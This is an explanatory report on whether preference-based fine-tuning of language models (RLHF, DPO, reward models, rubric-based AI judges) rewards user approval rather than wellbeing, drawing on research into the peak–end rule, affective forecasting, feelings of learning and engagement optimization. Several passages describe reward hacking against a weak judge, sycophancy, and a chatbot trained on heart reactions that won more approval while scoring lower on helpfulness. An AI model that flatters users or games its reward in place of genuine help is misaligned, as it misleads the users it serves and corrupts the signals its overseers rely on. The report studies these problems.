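# Rater judgments versus user wellbeing as targets for preference-based fine-tuning

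## What does preference-based fine-tuning reward, and how could that differ from a user's wellbeing?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a trained language model to produce more of the answers that people, or AI judges standing in for them, prefer. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Developers then train it further in a phase called post-training, where much of the guidance has come from judgments of which answer is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person or AI making the judgment is called the rater, and usually judges an answer within moments of reading it.

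Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. An answer may affect it weeks after the conversation, or not at all. The difference between what training rewards and what benefits users mattered little while people used language models mainly to rewrite paragraphs. But in *Position*, which argues for optimizing models for users' wellbeing, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that people increasingly bring these systems their relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. Whether a highly rated model also benefits its users depends on what the training rewards.

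### From a judgment to a reward

The standard example of preference-based fine-tuning is OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly the contractors would rank the answer. Third, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model to make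 high-scoring answers more likely. No person judged the answers in this third step, so the reward target, meaning the quantity that fine-tuning increases, was the reward model's prediction.

To turn choices between pairs into numbers, the reward model relies on a statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

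P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. In training, the developer starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the scores until the formula reproduces those choices as closely as it can. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models usually match only 60 to 75% of the human choices kept aside for testing. Some of the mismatch comes from disagreement among raters, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

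Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted choice, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the same choices as 2 and 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the fine-tuned model. A score therefore ranks an answer against others to the same prompt, but doesn't indicate whether any of them was good for the user. Lambert likewise notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer in the raw data need only be better than the alternatives on the screen, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

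Fine-tuning then looks for the model that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from where they stood before this step, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price the model would drift towards odd text on which the reward model's predictions are no longer accurate, or would give one high-scoring answer every time. The problem has an exact solution. If π0(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, the ideal fine-tuned model gives it with probability

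π(y) proportional to π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model can give only the answers A and B from the example above, each half of the time. With β = 1, the fine-tuned model gives A 73% of the time, which matches the raters' own split. With β = 0.25, it gives A about 98% of the time, even though raters chose B more than a quarter of the time. A moderate preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give the same answer almost every time. Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged this solution to express the reward as β times the logarithm of π(y)/π0(y), plus a term that cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model directly to the comparisons and so reaches the same solution without a separate reward model.

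The mathematics does not specify what the reward r represents. For a language model, it represents whatever led the raters to choose as they did. Reinforcement learning was developed on problems such as games and machine control, where a designer can state the goal and a higher reward does mean a better result. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the belief that a higher score corresponds to better behavior among the assumptions that RLHF took over from that earlier work.

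### Where the judgments come from

Paid annotators were the first source of preference data and remain an important one. They work from written guidelines. The InstructGPT contractors had instructions to infer what a prompt's writer wanted and to consider whether an answer was truthful and whether it might do harm. Such data is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 over about six weeks as small.

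Users are the second source. Many applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, or occasionally offer two answers and ask which is better. Some companies train on this feedback, while others only use it to compare models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained on the heart, or "Love", reaction that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, but at Meta's scale that was enough to build a training set of a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. They used it to train a reward model that predicts how likely a message is to receive a heart. They argued that expert annotators with a rulebook may not share everyday users' priorities.

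The third source is an AI judge that applies written principles. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes one common form, in which each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up their weights and divides by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for telling the user to seek urgent care and 3 for explaining why, and subtracts 4 for naming a dose without a warning. An answer that tells the user to seek urgent care without explaining why, and names a dose without a warning, earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. The criteria make the standard explicit, but the model still learns to satisfy the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which training with a weak judge steadily raised the reward while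 scores from a stronger panel of judges levelled off.

These sources overlap. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's developers trained the AI judge for one of their open models partly on votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. In the recipe of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an existing open reward model scores every answer, so the "RLHF" involves no new human judgments.

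All of them are now used alongside rewards that a program checks automatically, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. In 2022 the recipe consisted of imitation, a reward model and reinforcement learning against that model. By 2024 open recipes were adding a stage of automatically checked rewards after DPO, and in 2025 DeepSeek made large-scale training of this kind central to its R1 model. During 2026 many developers moved to training a set of specialist models and then teaching a single model to imitate each specialist in its own field. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten specialists this way.

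Preference judgments have a narrower role in these recipes. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary stage of reinforcement learning used automatically checked rewards, and RLHF came later to improve instruction-following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), three of the four reinforcement learning stages consist almost entirely of checkable reasoning problems, and a short RLHF phase aimed at chat follows them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without preference judgments, because a program could check the answer to every training prompt. RLHF is still used, though. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described an "alignment teacher", a chat specialist trained primarily by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data.

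Preference judgments take up a smaller part of training than they did in 2022, and what remains is concentrated on conversation. It is not possible to give percentages, because the detailed recipes come largely from developers of open models, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems. No program can check whether advice about a marriage was sound, so training on the exchanges that bear most on a user's wellbeing still has to use a judgment of some kind as the reward.

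### How a rating can differ from wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who repeatedly asks an assistant for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals, such as a partner becoming slow to reply to messages. The assistant answers that the partner is "probably just busy" and that there is no need to overthink it. Anderson and colleagues do not call this answer wrong, and on a given evening it may be both kind and true. Over several weeks, however, such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship, and that delay will never count against them if each answer is evaluated separately.

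A paid annotator comparing two replies to a worried message cannot know that the same person wrote much the same message the night before. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the general problem: their contractors had not written the prompts, could misread what the writer wanted and did not know the setting in which an answer would appear. They added that businesses buying access to a model may not have their own users' wellbeing in view either, since a business may want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. An AI judge that reads only the current conversation is no better informed than the annotator. Collecting heart reactions from users brings the rater closer, but the reward model then learns what pleased other people in other situations and applies it to this one. Distance may also help, because a stranger has less reason to prefer a reply that says all is well. Lambert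 reports a question that goes back to John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who writes a prompt should be kept from rating the answers to avoid sycophancy (flattery or agreement beyond what the evidence warrants).

Even if the training data contains the verdict of the user who asked, that verdict comes too early. The user feels calmer and presses the thumbs-up before the answer has affected the relationship, and the training procedure doesn't account for that later effect. In the InstructGPT setup, an episode ends once the model has answered one prompt and received its reward. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about what people would later do with the text. Han and colleagues looked somewhat further ahead. They treated hearts as a sign of lasting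 satisfaction partly because, among new users of Meta's chatbot, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That inference fails in the present example, because the user's problem is that they come back every evening with the same question.

Asking the user for a judgment later would narrow the gap between approval and benefit, but would not close it. After two months, when the consequences are known, the user may still be grateful to an assistant that was kind during a bad time, and may still resent one that asked whether the partner had been told about any of this, even if that question led to the conversation the couple needed. Approval is an attitude towards an answer, while benefit is the difference the answer made to the user's life compared with another answer, whose effects the user never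 experienced. Economists and psychologists make a related distinction between decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. How wide the gap can become also depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that.

In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues compared a baseline model with two versions that they had also trained to attract hearts, each on at least a million prompts from real users. The more strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model built on annotators' comparisons, was 16% lower. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, and the reward model itself was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Hearts rose most in role-play,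 relationship support and casual companionship. The experiment compared two kinds of rating and did not measure wellbeing, so it cannot establish that anybody was worse off. It does show that a model can gain approval, especially in the kinds of conversation the worried user might have, while its score on a separate measure of helpfulness falls.

### Where ratings serve well

Ratings still work when a reader can see at once whether an answer has succeeded. Anderson and colleagues give following instructions, explaining something clearly and producing working code as examples, and they would keep immediate preference as the objective for summarization, coding and retrieval. The InstructGPT results support this view. Contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When an answer should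 contain only information from a text in the prompt, a rater with the text can immediately catch anything made up, and on these tasks the fine-tuned models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Code is now a weaker example of what preference tuning does well, because a program can look right and still fail when somebody runs it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly", and developers who can run a test now tend to do so instead of asking a rater. But taste is a large part of what people want from a language model. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. There is no answer key and nobody could write a formula for it, yet most readers can say which one they like. Somebody who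 asks for a poem about a goldfish mostly wants one they like.

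## Do people's choices and ratings match what they experience?

Readers can tell at once whether they like a poem, but people find it harder to judge a job, a medical treatment or a piece of advice because they live with it for much longer. For most of the twentieth century, economists treated people's choices as sufficient evidence of what makes them happy. They assumed that people who want to be happy will choose whatever makes them so, and many thought that nobody could measure happiness directly. Psychologists have since tested that assumption by recording how people feel during an experience and comparing this with what the same people later remember and choose.

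### Five kinds of utility

The terms for these comparisons come from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). Experienced utility is pleasure and pain, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. Decision utility is what modern economists mean by the word, and they infer it from what people choose. Kahneman and colleagues kept both concepts and divided experienced utility further.

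An hour at the dentist illustrates the five notions of utility. Instant utility is how good or bad one moment of the hour feels, which the patient can report on a scale while still in the chair. Remembered utility is the patient's overall judgment of the hour afterwards. Predicted utility is how good or bad the patient expected the hour to be. Total utility is how good or bad the hour was with every moment counted, which a researcher calculates from the moment-by-moment reports. Decision utility is the weight the patient gives the visit when deciding whether to book another.

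In symbols, if u(t) is the instant utility at time t,

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a function that never falls as u rises and that gives a neutral moment the value zero. Kahneman and colleagues proved that, apart from some technical assumptions, total utility ranks episodes in this way exactly when three conditions hold. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its value unchanged, more pleasure at any moment never lowers the value, and exchanging one part of an episode for a better part raises it. It follows that the order of the moments makes no difference. Whether a person's feelings really add up like this is a separate dispute.

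The economist Paul Romer suggested an example in which decision utility and experienced utility differ. A patient with profound amnesia has two toasters. The one on the left gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is as likely to use that toaster as the other. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him, but the left one has lower experienced utility. An economist who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

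### What people remember of an episode

People with normal memories don't forget the shock, but they may not accurately remember how a longer experience felt. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed volunteers sixteen short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had one version lasting about 45 seconds and another lasting about two minutes. Viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt as they watched, then rated each film as a whole.

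The average of the most intense moment and the last moment predicted these later ratings well, with correlations of .77 for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Once the researchers accounted for this average, the film's length had almost no relation to the rating (.06 and −.02). Psychologists call the first finding the peak–end rule and the second duration neglect.

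Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same among patients having a colonoscopy, an often painful bowel examination, in a Toronto hospital. Patients reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the total amount of pain. The peak–end average correlated with that rating at .67, but the length of the procedure correlated with it at only .03, although length varied widely and averaged 23 minutes.

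The peak–end rule has an odd consequence, which shows up in two imaginary procedures with pain scored each minute:

| Procedure | Pain by the minute | Total pain | Worst minute | Last minute | Peak–end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Longer | 2, 5, 8, 4, 2 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The longer procedure includes all the pain of the shorter one, plus two more minutes of pain. According to the peak–end rule, the patient will still remember it as less bad because it ended more gently.

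Redelmeier and Kahneman tested whether ratings match experience in a study of 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended, without telling them why. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the moments just before it. Patients who had the longer procedure gave it clearly better ratings.

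A distorted memory matters more if people act on it. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and two colleagues, 1993) examined whether they do. In the short trial, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which still hurt. Participants then chose which trial to repeat.

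Of the 32 participants in the main experiment, 69% chose the long trial. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt better. Among the 21 people whose pain clearly fell during the last half-minute (from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale), 17 chose the long trial, compared with only five of the other 11. Participants had not lost track of time, since most answered correctly when asked how long the trials had lasted, and everyone took their hand out as soon as the rules allowed. According to Kahneman and colleagues, participants simply asked themselves which of two memories they disliked less.

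### How well the peak–end rule has held up

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results on the peak–end rule. The peak–end average correlated with people's overall evaluations at .58, and duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well. The two averages rise and fall together in most episodes, so a person who judged by the plain average would also seem to follow the peak–end rule.

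The imaginary procedures in the table don't separate the two explanations either. Pain averages 5 a minute in the shorter procedure and 4.2 in the longer one, so a patient who went by the average would also remember the longer one as milder. It is therefore uncertain whether the worst and last moments have special weight. Duration neglect is better supported, and it alone is enough to make remembered utility differ from total utility.

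The peak-end rule also fails in some settings. *Back to Bentham?* warned that the early experiments used short episodes in which people were passive and felt either good or bad throughout. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) describes three attempts to find the effect with small gifts, among 988 people aged 2 to 97. The rule implies that people should be less pleased by a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one than by the very desirable gift alone, but this did not happen at any age.

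Evidence from daily life is more favorable. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) used four samples, in which 1,889 people repeatedly reported their wellbeing during their daily lives. When these people later judged the whole period, they gave disproportionate weight to its peaks and its end. The size of this effect depended on how the question was worded and whether a peak was defined as a moment, a day or a week, so a better question might reduce the bias.

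Even where memory neglects duration, choosing by memory may be reasonable, because people have to live with their memories. Kahneman and colleagues partly allow for this in the theory of total utility. They treat a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling afterwards as a single outcome, so the pleasure of remembering counts too. The colonoscopy patients also had a practical interest in a better memory. In the full trial, published in 2003, Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman reported that patients who had the longer procedure were more likely to return for another colonoscopy. If that next examination finds a cancer early, the benefit far outweighs an extra minute of discomfort.

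The cold-water choices are hard to defend in the same way, because participants accepted another 30 seconds of pain and got nothing useful for it. A deeper disagreement is about memories that people value apart from any feelings they bring. A climber can be glad to have reached a summit after a miserable ascent, and would not swap the day for a pleasant one on the sofa. Kahneman and colleagues limited their analysis to cases where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that experienced utility is the right standard, and they didn't claim that a person like this climber is wrong.

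### Predicting a feeling

Memory helps only a little when people decide about something new, so they also have to predict how they will feel. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson called this affective forecasting, and found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a denial to make them much less happy for years. But people who had been denied tenure in the previous five years were about as happy as those who had received it.

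*Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) names two causes of such errors. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about (the focusing illusion). *Back to Bentham?* adds that people often judge a lasting state by the change that leads to it. When asked about life with paralyzed legs, for example, they imagine the tragedy of becoming paralyzed and pay less attention to the years that follow.

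People also have trouble predicting how much they will enjoy ordinary things only a few days ahead. In experiments by Kahneman and Jackie Snell, participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeated consumption.

### Wanting without liking

People can also pursue things they don't expect to enjoy. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished wanting, the motivation to get a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Part of their evidence came from rats in which researchers had destroyed nearly all the cells that supply parts of the brain with dopamine, a chemical messenger. These rats stopped seeking food and would starve unless somebody fed them, but when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips just as other rats do. They apparently still liked sugar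 but no longer wanted it.

Berridge and Robinson proposed that in addiction, repeated drug use makes people want the drug more while the pleasure stays the same or declines. This differs from a forecasting error, because a smoker may know that the next cigarette will bring little enjoyment and still light it. The evidence that wanting and pleasure can separate is much stronger for laboratory animals and addiction than for everyday habits such as checking a phone. But this separation means that returning to something often is weak evidence of enjoying it.

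### Feeling that one has learned

The studies of pain and pleasure compare one feeling with another. Learning offers a cleaner test because researchers can compare how much people feel they have learned with their exam scores. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard.

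The researchers randomly divided each course into two groups for two class meetings. In one meeting, a group heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved sample problems. In the other, the students first tried to solve the problems in small groups, and the instructor then explained the solution. The two groups had these formats in opposite orders, with the same handouts and solutions. At the end of each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question multiple-choice test that neither instructor had seen.

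Students who had worked on the problems themselves scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test, enough to lift an average student above about two-thirds of the class. Yet they felt they had learned less, by 0.56 standard deviations. Students also preferred the lecture when asked whether they would like all their physics courses taught that way.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of this to fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. Beginners mistake the ease of following a smooth explanation for understanding. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their own learning somewhat more accurately.

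Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, repeated the design with 146 second-year medical students and didn't find the same gap. Active classes again raised test scores, by 0.27 standard deviations, but this time they also raised the feeling of learning, by 0.56. These students had already worked in teams during their first year, and they spent only a minute or two on each question before the instructor explained the answer. Either difference could explain the result, but the trial wasn't designed to test this.

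Experience with active learning may matter in physics as well. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall course evaluations rose in every Harvard course his team had converted to active learning. But *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in courses with little. Students' sense of how much they have learned evidently depends on how hard the work is and how used to it they are, and sometimes they feel they have learned less when they have learned more.

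### Do people choose what they expect to make them happy?

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) found that people's hypothetical choices are related to what they expect would make them happier. They put hypothetical decisions to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults and students at Cornell University. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 with six. Most respondents said which job they would choose. They also said which would give them a happier life, or answered a similar question about their satisfaction.

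The option people said they would choose matched the one they expected to make them happier 83% of the time on average. The mismatches were mostly in one direction. In the Denver sample, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would choose the money, and only 1% did the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favored money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness.

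Benjamin and colleagues also asked the Cornell students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Expected happiness accounted for 38% of the variation in the students' choices, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status contributed most. The other aspects mattered more in the kinds of decision that students had named as important. For the choice between following an interest and taking a more practical career, adding them raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%. In a choice between an apple and an orange, only 5% of the students who expected one to make them happier chose the other.

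When asked whether any mismatch between their choice and their expected happiness had been a mistake, only 7% of the students said yes, although 23% thought they would regret it. Many explained that they had put their family's happiness or a long-term goal ahead of their own pleasure. These answers make it hard to treat every departure from happiness as an error.

These choices were all hypothetical, but similar differences appear in a real decision with large consequences. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after they had submitted their rankings of residencies, the hospital posts where new doctors train. The students weighed features such as prestige quite differently in their rankings than in their expectations of wellbeing. Their rankings were closer to their expected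 satisfaction with life than to their expected day-to-day happiness.

In both surveys, people predicted their happiness, and nobody checked how the options turned out. The 83% agreement is therefore compatible with Gilbert and Wilson's findings, since a person can choose the job they expect to make them happiest and be wrong about which job that is.

### From an episode to a chatbot answer

None of these experiments involved a language model. The peak–end rule is the finding that applies least well to ratings of a single answer, because it describes how people judge a past episode from memory, and a rater comparing two answers on a screen can reread both. The rule may apply to ratings of a whole conversation, where a warm final message could make up for a good deal of unhelpful advice in the rating.

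Comparing answers side by side may protect raters from one kind of mistake. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people looked at hypothetical records of pain like those in the table. When people judged the records one at a time, most followed the peak–end rule and rated the longer ordeal as milder. When they chose directly between a long and a short record, they almost always picked the one with less pain. A paid annotator also compares options directly, while a user who presses a thumbs-up button usually judges one answer alone. But the people in those experiments could see all the pain in both options, whereas an annotator cannot see the consequences of either reply.

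An outside judge doesn't necessarily correct for a user's bias either. When the doctors in the Toronto study rated their patients' overall discomfort, they followed the peak–end rule and neglected duration, just as the patients did.

A user who gives a thumbs-up because they feel calmer is partly reporting instant utility, and that calm is a real benefit that counts toward their overall wellbeing. But they can only predict how the advice will affect them over the following weeks. Forecasting errors therefore affect ratings of advice, especially advice about a large change such as leaving a job, to which the user will probably adapt more than they expect.

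The findings of Benjamin and colleagues partly support using ratings. A user may prefer an answer because it serves a purpose or a family obligation, which a measure of happiness alone would miss. Their results also suggest that expected happiness is a better guide to what people want in small matters than in important ones, so a developer who replaced ratings with predicted happiness would capture users' preferences less well on important questions.

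The physics experiment applies most directly, because students now ask chatbots for help with the same kind of problem. One answer might give the full solution in clear steps, and another might ask the student to try the first step alone. If the Harvard result carries over, students will rate the full solution higher and learn less from it. If the medical students are the better guide, students may both prefer the second answer and learn more from it. A developer couldn't tell from ratings which is true and would have to test the students.

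## What happens when a product is optimized for engagement?

A company can track what people do with a product instead of asking them to rate it. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show each person, worked this way long before chatbots did. Few people answer surveys, but an app can record what every user clicks, how long they watch and whether they come back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, reports that most such platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching.

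Results depend on which behavior a platform optimizes for. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks to a mixture of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but over the longer run more users kept coming back. Both targets rest on economists' assumption that what people do reveals what they want.

### Two selves in one user

A platform may want to make its users happy but be able to observe only their behavior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl, although the guest may have been hoping somebody would take it away.

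Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. The time each item takes would be worth W if the user spent it elsewhere.

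The impulsive self reacts faster. Each item appeals to it with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". When an item does appeal, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self can end the session only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it correctly anticipates how long the impulsive self will keep the user there. Welfare in the model means the welfare of the reflective self.

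A session therefore has two parts. The user first sees 1/(1 − q) items on average while interested, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The impulsive self then holds the user for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, making the content more moreish has the following effect:

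| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that experimented with p and measured only session length would settle on 0.8. Sessions would then be three times as long as at the start, but the user would get no benefit from them. If the platform moved p any further, its most engaged user would suddenly quit.

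Longer sessions can also come with higher welfare. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer, sessions grow from two items to four and welfare doubles from 4 to 8. Raising p also lengthens sessions, so the platform cannot tell from session length which change it has made. Content can also become both more moreish and more valuable. If v = 3 + 2p, welfare climbs from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.88.

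The main theorem shows that there are only two possible reasons why the content that maximizes engagement would give less welfare than other content the platform could have shown. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos on something that one short video could explain. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

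This problem can arise without a greedy platform, and changing the business model would not remove it. But the model optimistically assumes that a user's reflective self predicts its own welfare correctly and quits as soon as the app stops being worthwhile. Research on affective forecasting suggests that real people make such predictions badly. Someone who underestimates how long they will scroll could keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

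### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Twitter was a good place to compare engagement with what people say they want, because users could choose between a timeline ranked by predicted engagement and one with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), 806 American users installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked timeline, while the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

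The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and political ones expressed more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. They also made readers angrier (0.27) and slightly happier (0.12). Yet participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted to see its political tweets less than the latest political ones, by 0.18. Twitter had already found in its own experiments that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site.

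Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative by re-ranking each person's tweets, about twenty per person, according to that person's answers. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, which suggests that people can want a feed that is pleasant for them but unfair to others.

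The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and twenty tweets are far fewer than the platform can choose from. Participants also answered right after reading each tweet, so the audit compared one short-term signal with another. It did not follow users to see how they fared.

### Taking the product away

Researchers can test whether a product makes people better off by paying some users to stop using it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this kind on Facebook in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 2,743 users through Facebook advertisements and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for those four weeks. The median answer was $100. The trial included the 61% who asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a randomly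 chosen group of them to deactivate, while the rest carried on as usual.

Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. Their subjective wellbeing, an index that includes happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 54th percentile. They also knew less about the news (by 0.19 standard deviations) and held less polarized views on political issues (by 0.16).

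The gain in wellbeing is small and uncertain. Participants knew whether they had given up Facebook, and may have expected to feel better. The improvement was not statistically significant when they reported their current feelings by text message each day, so the result may depend on whether people are asked about a moment or about life as a whole. The trial also left out the people who valued Facebook most. But in a much larger study that Allcott and a different team published in 2025, deactivating Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election also improved users' emotional state, by 0.06 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.04.

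When the four weeks ended and participants were free to return to Facebook, those who had deactivated used it about a fifth less than the others and asked for less money to give it up again. Allcott and colleagues infer that the usual economic measures of a product's value, which are based on how much money people would accept to give it up, may overstate the benefit of Facebook.

These measures can also mislead when people use a product because everyone else does, rather than on impulse. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students named the sums they would pay or accept to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Participants knew they might have to act on their answers, which gave them a reason to be honest.

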